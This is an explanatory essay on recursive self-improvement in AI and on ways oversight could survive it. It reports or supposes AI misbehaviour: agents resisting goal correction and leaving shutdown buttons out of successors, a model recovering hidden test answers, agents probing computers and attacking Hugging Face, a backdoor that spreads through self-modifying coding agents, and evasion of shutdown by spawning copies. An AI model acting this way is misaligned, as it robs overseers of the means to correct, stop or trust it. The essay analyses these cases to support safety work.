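| Writing the reward that trains a simulated robot | 0.060 → 0.0 | 0.060 → 0.348 | 0.060 → 0.372 |

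Hyperagents matched the older system at programming and did far better than that system's original version on other tasks. Its lead over the version whose improvement procedure engineers had tailored by hand was too small to be statistically significant.

The improvement is also smaller than the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 suggests. Zhang and colleagues say the first agent scored 0.0 because its answers were not in the required format. A coin toss would get half of the accept-or-reject decisions right, and an existing reviewing program scored 0.630.

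The more important experiment tested whether the meta agent had improved. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on the paper and robot tasks and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent, let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds and measured how much the task agents improved. The gain was 0.0 with the original meta agent and 0.630 with the developed ones. It was 0.620 when the researchers transferred only the meta agent and 0.100 when they transferred only the task agent, so the improvement was mostly in the procedure for producing task agents. The developed meta agents had acquired a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked, which are useful for almost any task.

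This is good evidence for a reusable change in U, but weaker evidence that such changes build on one another. When the researchers let all parts evolve for 200 rounds, hyperagents with the transferred improvements reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The transfer seems to have given the hyperagents a head start without clearly raising their final scores. When the system started from a strong human-written marking program, it raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601.

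The language model inside the hyperagents stayed frozen. In the terms used for the refund assistant, the hyperagents changed their scaffold but did not change θ, so they are self-modifying systems built on a model that does not modify itself. The tasks and scoring were also fixed, and in the main experiments so was the rule for choosing which agent to develop next. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

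Other research systems change different parts. GENOME applies evolutionary search to LoRA adapters, which are model parameters. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search evaluates agents. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it evaluates each agent by the performance of all its descendants. An agent's own score may be a poor predictor of its descendants' performance, which is a practical example of Walsh's distinction.

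Many such systems stop improving after a few rounds. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* attributes this partly to poor feedback. Without an outside check, language models often fail to correct their own reasoning and may make it worse. Models that learn from the output of earlier models can also produce less varied output with each generation. The paper concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached Yampolskiy's recursive level.

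### AI research inside the laboratories

Far more computing power and money go into AI that helps a company's staff build the next model. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May 2026. Lines merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

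Code is only part of research, so Anthropic also estimates how much of the whole process its model directs. In a September 2026 post, it estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Work that Claude "leads" is still supervised by humans, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The figures are compatible, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. If a share p of the work becomes k times faster, the whole becomes faster by the factor

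1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

If programming takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes the programming four times faster, the whole project goes 1.43 times faster. Even if programming took no time, the project would go only 1.67 times faster, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and work out what the results mean.

People also judge their own productivity poorly, which weakens surveys of staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several such estimates. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported a factor of 1.4 to 2. OpenAI measured use instead, and said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal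 coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. It gave no starting figure, so the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

On Pu and colleagues' scale, this work affects every level. AI writes software that trains the next model, which affects B. It also writes tools that researchers use to plan changes, and these tools are part of U. But people still choose most of the aims and decide which results to keep, so this is a case of Yampolskiy's indirect self-improvement, with AI doing a growing share of the work.

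### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement" because writers use it so inconsistently. Fully automating research would not guarantee such acceleration, because progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding good ideas rose fast enough.

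Their loop has three links. A more capable AI adds to research effort, more effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make the next AI more capable. The loop sustains an acceleration if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% of growth in research effort. They set r to 1 because efficiency and effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on this index. c, about 6.5, measures how strongly capability responds to efficiency, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

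With r = 1 and c = 6.5, e has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so the condition would have been met if Anthropic's research was more than about 15% more productive with Opus 4.8 than with Opus 4.7.

Nobody has measured e directly. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the best Claude model of that month. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), an increase of about 9%. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appears to be getting stronger.

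They acknowledge that the conclusion is fragile. Since 9% is an average over 16 points, the most recent points may have been worth more. The threshold is also uncertain. Their highest listed estimate of algorithmic progress is a factor of 10 a year. If research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the fourfold figure would exceed. But METR's survey figures would give only 2% to 4% per point, below even the lower threshold. The conclusion therefore depends on two numbers that only the laboratories could measure well.

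An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using one unit of computing power. If AI makes one process 100 times more efficient and can't improve the other, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01. Efficiency has almost doubled, but further progress on the same process will add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They think growth spurts are likely because AI will probably help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

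For the same reason, AI might become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. The loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. Its abilities in medicine or law could lag behind if they depend on data that better algorithms cannot replace.

### A working group that had to define the phrase

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes a working group he joined in October 2026 at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. The group had to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and left. The others soon realised that they had to be clearer about what they meant.

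They asked whether the phrase applies if people still carry out some steps in building the next model while AI speeds up the overall process. Conitzer remarks that this "already seems true today". They also asked about an AI that does all the work while people only supply hardware or approve its proposals. Even with a shared definition, the members had different outcomes in mind. Some pictured a stronger version of current AI, others pictured robots that build factories, and others pictured an AI whose thinking people could not follow.

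Conitzer also ran a small test. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and later to improve it. The AI did both without further help, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the AI that built it, largely because little computing power was available, he thinks. The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested that machines below some critical complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves. Conitzer's test shows that an AI can carry out the steps of building another AI, but it doesn't show that an AI can build one better than itself.

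The main definitions in use give different answers about the present:

| What counts as recursive self-improvement | Who discusses it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A technology contributes to its own improvement | Cunningham and colleagues, who find it too broad | True of computers for decades |
| AI does part of the work on the next model and speeds it up | Conitzer | Already seems true |
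| A system revises its procedure for improvement and uses it again | Pu and colleagues | Shown in experiments with a frozen model and fixed tests |
| AI carries out the whole process of its own improvement | Favaro and Clark | No known case |
| Gains keep growing from one version to the next | Yampolskiy | Hypothetical |

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* says that no deployed system has convincingly achieved it. Both statements can be correct if they use the term differently. Amodei's is correct if the term refers to AI that does a growing part of the work on its successors, and the paper's is correct if the term requires a lasting improvement in the ability to improve.

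Forecasts also need care, because some are about what an AI could do without people and others are about how fast the field would move. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI could build its own successor autonomously. In a METR study of August 2025, experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. An AI could build its successor alone and still take as long as a human team, so Clark could be right even if that acceleration never happened.

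## How oversight could survive changes a system makes to itself

Once the refund assistant can rewrite its own instructions, a test result may describe a version that is no longer in use. Suppose the retailer tested the assistant on 500 sample requests and found that it sent every large refund to a supervisor. After each rewrite, the retailer has to test again or find some other reason to believe that the assistant still does this.

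Retesting a system after it changes helps only if the test stays the same. An assistant that can edit the sample requests in its test might drop the hardest ones because a shorter test runs faster, and its score would rise even though it had not improved. Pu and colleagues warn that a change to the improvement procedure can invalidate earlier verification. If a system can also modify its auditing or rollback procedures, later changes may weaken oversight.

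### Which agents keep their goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent agent will protect its goals from change, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed this argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent values its future.

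In one model of self-modification, an agent acts on the world at each step and also chooses the utility function or policy it will use at the next step. For example, a chess program starts with a utility function that rewards winning. It then discovers a bug that lets it install a new utility function, which gives every situation the maximum score of 1.

Some invented numbers show how three kinds of agent would respond. Suppose that the program wins 60% of its games, and that after the change it would win only 5% because every move would be equally good to it. Each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. An average score of x in every game is then worth

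x + 0.9x + 0.9²x + … = x / (1 − 0.9) = 10x

The program plays the first game as usual, and any change in its play starts with the second.

| Agent | How it values the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that it will play as it does now | 6 | 6 |
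| Realistic | By its present utility function, predicting how it will really play | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.05 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep getting a perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so it might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal.

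Everitt and colleagues prove that any policy a realistic agent switches to will do as well as its first one, judged by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had shown that an agent will not change its goal if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The later theorem also covers ties, where modifying itself is no better or worse than staying the same, so the agent may make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

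The theorem assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows which actions would modify it. It also does not rule out the agent tampering with the information it receives. The chess program could keep its utility function but alter the software that reports the results, so that every game appears to be a win.

Keeping a goal is useful only if the goal was right. Suppose the retailer told its assistant to satisfy customers, and now wants to replace this goal with the refund policy. Generous refunds satisfy 90% of customers, while the policy would satisfy 70%. With the same discount as before, a realistic assistant values keeping its present goal at 9 and accepting the correction at 0.9 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.2, so it has a reason to resist the correction. An agent that learns its goals gradually may similarly prefer to stop learning before its present goal changes.

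### When small planning errors grow

Real agents do not plan perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent whose choices may fall short of the best available by a small amount ε. If it can modify itself, its expected loss at step t can be as large as about

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

Here γ is the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the chess example, and the second term is the most the agent could lose.

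The loss can grow because the agent gives little weight to the distant future. With γ = 0.9, losing everything 66 steps from now means losing 10 units of value at that time, which is worth 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or slightly less than 0.01, when discounted to the present. An agent with ε = 0.01 could therefore adopt a modification that ruins its performance from step 67 onwards, and its choice would still count as almost optimal today. The possible loss, which would stay at 0.01 without self-modification, grows from 0.01 at the first step to about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45.

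Wrong information is less dangerous in this model than poor planning. If an agent plans perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 0.2 out of 10, however long it runs. It never chooses a modification that scores worse under its slightly wrong utility function, so the error does not grow.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would deteriorate this much. They also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. But the result shows that even if an agent plans almost perfectly, its performance is not guaranteed to stay close to perfect.

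### Why a system has trouble vouching for its successor

Another approach is to let each version check the next. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied how an agent could reason reliably about a more intelligent successor. They called this Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. An agent therefore has to reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms.

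The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue had to do the same. They could not predict its exact moves. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, so they could conclude that it was trying to win, as the Alignment Forum's *Vingean reflection* describes.

An agent needs some justification for trusting its future self. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a "procrastination paradox", in which an agent that has this trust without a reason puts off a task forever because it can always do it later. A mathematical proof would be a much better justification, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what such proofs can establish.

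Let □φ mean "this proof system can prove statement φ". Löb's theorem says:

If the system proves (□φ → φ), then it proves φ.

The expression in brackets means "if I can prove φ, then φ is true". *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can prove this about a statement only when it can already prove the statement itself.

Suppose the refund assistant takes an action only after proving it safe, and wants to install a successor that follows the same rule with the same proof system. It does not know what the successor will do, so it tries to reason in general:

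1. The successor will act only if it has proved the action safe.
2. If the successor proves an action safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The assistant can check the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step has the form □φ → φ, which here means that if an action can be proved safe, then it is safe. If the assistant could prove this step for every action, then by Löb's theorem it could prove every action safe, including paying out the retailer's whole bank balance. An assistant with a reliable proof system therefore cannot prove the second step for every action.

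Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. It also applies to a successor with a stronger proof system, because that system can prove everything the assistant's can. The assistant could prove that a successor with a weaker proof system is trustworthy, but then each version would have to reason less powerfully than the one before.

Researchers have looked for other grounds for trust. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, report Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) aims only for approximate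 trust over a limited period.

These results concern idealised agents, and MIRI itself considers it unlikely that real agents would rely entirely on formal proofs. The Löbian obstacle does not prevent an agent or a person from proving something specific about a successor. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin suggests requiring programs that modify themselves to supply a proof with each modification. For example, the retailer could require a proof that the payment software still rejects refunds above 50 euros. That proof would concern a short program, so nobody would have to trust the assistant's reasoning.

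### Accepting correction and passing it on

If the original goal may be wrong and nobody can prove that a successor is trustworthy, people need a way to correct the system later. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its developers try to change it or shut it down, even if its goals would otherwise give it a reason to resist. A corrigible agent must also pass this property on to any successor or subsystem it creates.

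An agent that accepts shutdown may still build a successor that does not. Soares and colleagues examined an agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button because its utility function compensates it exactly for whatever it would lose if someone pressed the button. This agent has no reason to prevent the press, but also no reason to make a successor behave the same way. If it expects a value of 10 whether or not the successor has a working button, and building the button would lower that value by 0.1, it will leave the button out. None of the designs that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements.

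A retailer can control some successors without their cooperation. If every version needs the same key to reach the payment software, an employee can cancel the key. This does not work if the assistant can create new keys or start a successor on a rented server that the retailer does not know about.

### A security flaw that passed to successors

A compiler is a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described one that secretly inserted a flaw into its output, even when it translated a new copy of itself, so clean source code still produced a flawed compiler. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked whether something similar could happen to programming agents that modify themselves.

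Roesner and Kohno tested the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and a third system called the Self-Improving Coding Agent. The language model inside each one stayed fixed, and only the scaffold changed. They contaminated the test tasks that the agents used to improve themselves, so that agents got better scores if they left out a standard security check. They then ran the resulting agents three times on each of ten ordinary tasks where there was no reason to leave out the check.

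In the successful experiments, all 30 solutions contained the flaw, but none did when the agents had improved themselves on clean tasks. The outcome also depended on the combination of model and scaffold. One model wrote a flawed tool but never used it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the flaw in two systems but not in the third, the Darwin Gödel Machine. That system normally tells its agents to look for general improvements, and it adopted the flaw only after Roesner and Kohno changed those instructions.

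The contaminated agents then continued to evolve on clean tasks, which no longer rewarded the flaw but did not penalise it either. The flaw still appeared in 28 of 30 solutions from the Darwin Gödel Machine and in all 30 from the Self-Improving Coding Agent. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, a general security benchmark plus one task about this flaw reduced the number only to 27. Tasks designed specifically to penalise the flaw reduced it to 8.

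A review of a system's changes to itself needs a standard independent of the score the system optimizes. The Self-Improving Coding Agent has a review committee of three language models with different instructions. The committee approved the harmful changes because those changes improved the test scores. In one run, the part of the system that proposes changes labelled the new behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and recommended limiting it. The committee requested only simpler wording, and the flaw remained.

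Roesner and Kohno ran each condition only once or twice, and the attacker must control the test tasks. The flaw was also in written instructions and tools, where a person could find and delete it. A change to the model's parameters would be much harder to find.

### Measuring drift over repeated updates

Developers would like to notice gradual changes before they cause harm. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index that compares a system's current answers with its original ones:

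GDI = 0.38M + 0.29D + 0.21S + 0.12V

M measures the change in meaning, D the change in the overall distribution of answers, S the change in structure (such as length and formatting), and V the change in vocabulary. The index was calibrated on a small set of tasks, and its alarm threshold was set at 0.44.

They then had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, improve its work on 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds each:

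| Type of task | Quality, first → last | Average drift | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 → 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 → 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 → 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the broken rules involved fabricated information, but average drift on the truthfulness tasks was below the alarm threshold. Separate checks for specific faults found faults that the index missed, so a low index does not mean that the answers are safe.

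The experiment provides only weak evidence about self-modifying AI. Each "update" prompted the model to improve its answer but did not change its parameters. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same process without safeguards, so it is unclear how much the safeguards helped. The process also stopped when drift passed the threshold, which by itself would keep average drift low. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that reached a stable result, 27.5% and 91.5%.

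The index also measures distance from the starting point, not from what people want. If the refund assistant misleads customers from the beginning and keeps doing so, its drift is zero. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss a problem that was already present.

### Checks the system cannot change

The simplest safeguard is a set of tests outside the system's reach. The retailer can store its 500 sample requests on a separate server and run them after every change. The assistant must not be able to edit the tests, and it should not be able to read the answers. While preparing their experiments, Roesner and Kohno found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recovered hidden tests and solutions from the stored history of the task files, so they removed this history before running the main experiments.

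Each new version should meet a standard based on the original version as well as the previous one. If the retailer accepts a 1% loss of accuracy compared with the previous version, 20 updates can reduce accuracy by 18%, because 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82. If it allows a 1% loss compared with the original, accuracy cannot fall by more than 1% in total.

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of standard to make language models safer over several rounds. In each round, software attacks the current model, trains candidate replacements on the successful attacks, and chooses the safest one that still follows instructions and does not refuse too many harmless requests. The limits for both conditions are relative to the initial model. If no candidate passes, the current model stays in place and the process ends.

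Across four models, the average success rate of an attack not used in training fell from 86% to 31%. Substantial but incomplete improvement is therefore possible with fixed tests. Zheng and colleagues kept both the search procedure and the tests the same throughout, so their results do not show what happens when a system changes those too.

A change to the improvement procedure needs a longer test because its effects appear only in later versions. The retailer could use Pu and colleagues' method of comparing old and new procedures. It would run both for ten updates from the same version, then compare how well the resulting assistants handle refunds and whether they still send large ones to a supervisor. Existing studies of such procedures focus more on gains in ability than on whether safety rules survive and people can still intervene.

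Not every change needs a person's approval. The retailer could let the assistant reword its greetings but require an employee to authorise changes to refund limits, tools, tests or the update procedure. Access controls would have to enforce this, since the assistant might rewrite an instruction that tells it to ask for permission. The retailer would also have to limit the number of approval requests, because an employee who receives 200 a day will probably approve many without reading them.

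If a change causes harm, the retailer needs to be able to restore an earlier version. The fault could be in the system prompt, a tool, a stored memory or the parameters, so the retailer has to save all of them together, where the assistant cannot alter them. It also has to remove anything a faulty version left elsewhere, as OpenAI learned when its agents found material from earlier agents in the package store. Restoring a version does not recover money the assistant has already paid out. According to Pu and colleagues, there is still little evidence about systems that people repaired and then allowed to continue changing.

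How often to repeat the review depends on how quickly damage can grow. In the example based on the work of Tětek and colleagues, restoring the original agent every 22 steps would limit the possible loss to about 0.1 or less. Nobody knows the corresponding interval for a real product, so the retailer would do better to review the assistant after every important change as well as on fixed dates.

### Developers' thresholds and safety cases for training

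AI developers set thresholds for when a model's contribution to AI research requires stronger safeguards. Three leading developers used the following thresholds in 2025. They revise them from time to time, so the current wording may differ.

| Developer and policy | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automated AI research, shown by an agent better than human research scientists or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |
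| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Can dramatically accelerate the rate at which AI scales up |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

Before research speeds up, developers can test whether a model can do a researcher's work. They can measure a speedup only after it has begun, when there may be less time to strengthen safeguards. But automated research isn't necessarily faster, so testing only for automation could also mislead them.

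All these thresholds concern AI research, so they would not apply to a refund assistant that rewrites its own instructions, even if it removed the rule about large refunds. A model could also pass one of the thresholds while people still approved every change to its successor. The thresholds therefore cannot replace rules about what a system may change and who must approve the changes.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. A safety case for a finished product can rely on tests of that product, but one for a training run has to cover versions of the model that do not exist when the run begins. It would need limits that hold whatever the model learns, such as a sealed network, as well as tests of intermediate versions and conditions for stopping the run.

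OpenAI's internal research model grew more likely to probe the surrounding computers during a training run. A test partway through that run might have revealed the change before the agents attacked Hugging Face. If an AI can also alter the training procedure during the run, the developer would have to revise the safety case before each alteration takes effect.

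## Arguments about AI risk that change what "AI" refers to

Equivocation is using one word in two senses within a single argument. Suppose a manager at the online retailer reasons that the company's AI has never paid out money by mistake, so it is safe to connect the AI to the bank account. The premise is true, but it refers to a chat assistant that had no means of paying anyone, while the conclusion refers to an agent with a payment tool. Because both are called "AI", the manager may not notice the difference.

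### The substitution test

A reader can check an argument for such shifts in four steps:

1. Write out every premise and the conclusion as full sentences.
2. In each sentence, replace "AI" with "model", "system", "agent" or "self-modifying AI", choosing the term that makes the sentence most plausible.
3. If the same term fits everywhere, the argument does not equivocate between these meanings, though it may fail for other reasons.
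4. If the term changes, write down the extra claim that would connect the two, and ask what supports it.

The argument "the model has property P, so the agent has P" is invalid as it stands. It becomes valid with a bridging premise, "if the model has P, an agent built on it has P too". How plausible that premise is depends on P. If a model can write Polish, an agent built on it almost certainly can too, but an agent built on a model that answers questions about refunds correctly may still pay the wrong customer.

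An argument that fails the test can still have a true conclusion. The manager could check the bridging premise by running the agent on 1,000 simulated refunds. He could also narrow the conclusion to what he already knows, that the assistant is safe to use in chat.

### Three reassuring arguments

In the argument "It only predicts text, so it cannot seek power," the premise describes a model, but the conclusion covers anything that someone might build with it. The argument also needs the premise that nothing built from text predictions can pursue an outcome. This is doubtful, because a scaffold can execute the text as commands and developers rarely train a model only to predict text. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, mentions a view that systems trained only to reproduce given examples cannot have goals, but he points out that commercial language models also go through reinforcement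 learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Even if the view is right, it therefore applies to few products. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) disputes the view and argues that training on next-word prediction can produce dangerous goals.

It is safe to conclude only that a model has no way to acquire power if it just predicts text, it has no tools, and nobody acts on its output. A model stored as a file on a disk meets these conditions, but hardly any AI that people use does.

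In the argument "It refuses harmful requests, so it will act safely," the subject changes from a chat system to an agent. Tests have found that a model's refusals in chat don't reliably predict how it will behave when it uses tools. The argument also moves from requests to actions. Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so they had no harmful request to refuse. A developer can partly repair the argument by testing the model in the scaffold that customers will use, on harmless tasks that have a harmful shortcut. If the model avoids the shortcuts, that would support the conclusion that it will act safely on similar tasks with similar permissions.

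"We can switch it off." "It" may refer to one process, a service or every copy of the weights:

| What people switch off | Who can do it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| One run of an agent | Its operator | Other runs, and changes the agent made elsewhere |
| A service | The company that hosts it | The weights, and customers who depend on the service |
| The developer's copies of the weights | The developer | Stolen or downloaded copies, and forgotten checkpoints |
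| Every copy of the weights | Nobody, once anyone can download them | No copies, if someone could do it |

Ending one run is enough to stop many mishaps. For a larger failure, the bridging premise is that the people who control the switch will notice the problem in time, be willing to act, and reach every copy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists distributed systems, human dependence and the difficulty of detection among the reasons an off switch may not be enough. For example, a hospital that schedules every operation through an AI service may hesitate to turn it off. Staff may also miss a copy, as OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face attack. A company that hosts its own model can make the premise more likely to hold by keeping a list of all copies and practising a shutdown. For a model with public weights, the argument holds only for particular runs and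 services.

### Two alarming arguments

The argument "the model deceived its testers, so deployed AI deceives" moves from one system, tested with its own prompt and tools, to products with other prompts and tools. The conclusion follows only if the conditions that led to deception also occur in ordinary use. Without evidence that they do, the test supports only the claim that someone can build a deceptive system from the model, as Apollo Research's tests did.

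A developer can look for direct evidence in records of real use. If reviewers read n randomly chosen sessions and find no deception, they can be 95% confident that the true rate r is below the value that solves

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean sessions, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. The calculation assumes that the reviewers would recognise deception, which is the hardest part.

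In the argument "AI writes most of the code, so AI is improving itself", the premise is true of agents at Anthropic, but the conclusion describes a self-modifying AI. Getting from one to the other requires showing that the code helps to produce a better successor, that the successor counts as the same AI, and that it will in turn be better at producing the next one. Whether a successor counts as "itself" depends on how the word is defined, and nobody outside the laboratories can yet measure how much each version adds to the next. The evidence so far supports only the narrower conclusion that AI does a growing share of the work.

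This link could quickly become stronger. Conitzer, who had an AI train a model far weaker than itself, thinks that an AI with much more computing power might be able to train a model better than itself after only a few important improvements to the algorithms. He adds that AI already produces new research ideas, and that researchers sometimes find a good idea by trying many.

### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

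A well-known charge of equivocation concerns the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the argument that AI could cause human extinction. They reconstruct it roughly as follows:

- Premise 1: Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
- Premise 2: Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
- Conclusion: Superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

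They call the first premise the singularity claim. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any goal. Bostrom's standard example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis, but each in a different sense of "intelligence". They think the singularity claim needs general intelligence. Bostrom uses this sense when he defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in almost every field. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. Because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion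 does not follow.

Müller and Cannon consider the objection that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. They answer that the orthogonality thesis would then apply only to the instrumental part, and the rest might still affect an AI's goals. They therefore try to use "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises.

The second premise becomes doubtful if it refers to general intelligence. People can reconsider their goals. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand might conclude that doing so wastes their life. An AI that surpasses people in almost every field should be at least as good at this kind of reflection, so it might abandon a goal like making paperclips.

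The first premise becomes doubtful if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaGo already play better than any person, yet they threaten nobody because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider its electricity supply, its opponent's weaknesses and its own survival. Müller and Cannon call this moving between frames. They compare it to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. If an AI can widen its frame this far, they see no reason why it could not also consider its own goals.

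They illustrate the point with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved Go program. In their view, the standard argument requires the program to have some thoughts but not others:

| Thoughts the program is supposed to have | Thoughts it is supposed not to have |
|---|---|
| I cannot win if someone turns me off | Some things matter more than winning at Go |
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent | It is more honourable to win by playing better |
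| Killing all humans would improve my chances | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal |

Müller and Cannon consider two further assumptions that might save the argument. The first is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, so reflection could not reveal a better one. Defenders of the argument would have to state and defend this view and, according to Müller and Cannon, have not done so. The second is that an AI might know what is right but have no motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon ask whether this is possible, and note that an argument with this assumption would no longer require the orthogonality thesis.

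They conclude that there is as yet no sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI, but that a highly capable instrumental AI could still do great damage through bad design or misuse. They recommend further study because they may have made a mistake.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An AI with the goal of making paperclips can use physics, psychology and even ethics, because all help it predict and influence people. He cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would serve no goal.

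He accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake. But the AI needs a standard to decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, and while it reflects, that standard is still the number of paperclips. It will therefore normally keep its goal, for the reason Omohundro gave.

Häggström allows exceptions in which an AI would change its own goal. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy a paperclip maker and every paperclip it can find, unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it does, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Changing its goal would lead to more paperclips than keeping it, so the paperclip maker changes it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses cases that depend on an AI's environment as counterexamples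 to a strong version of the thesis, but they don't refute the weak version.

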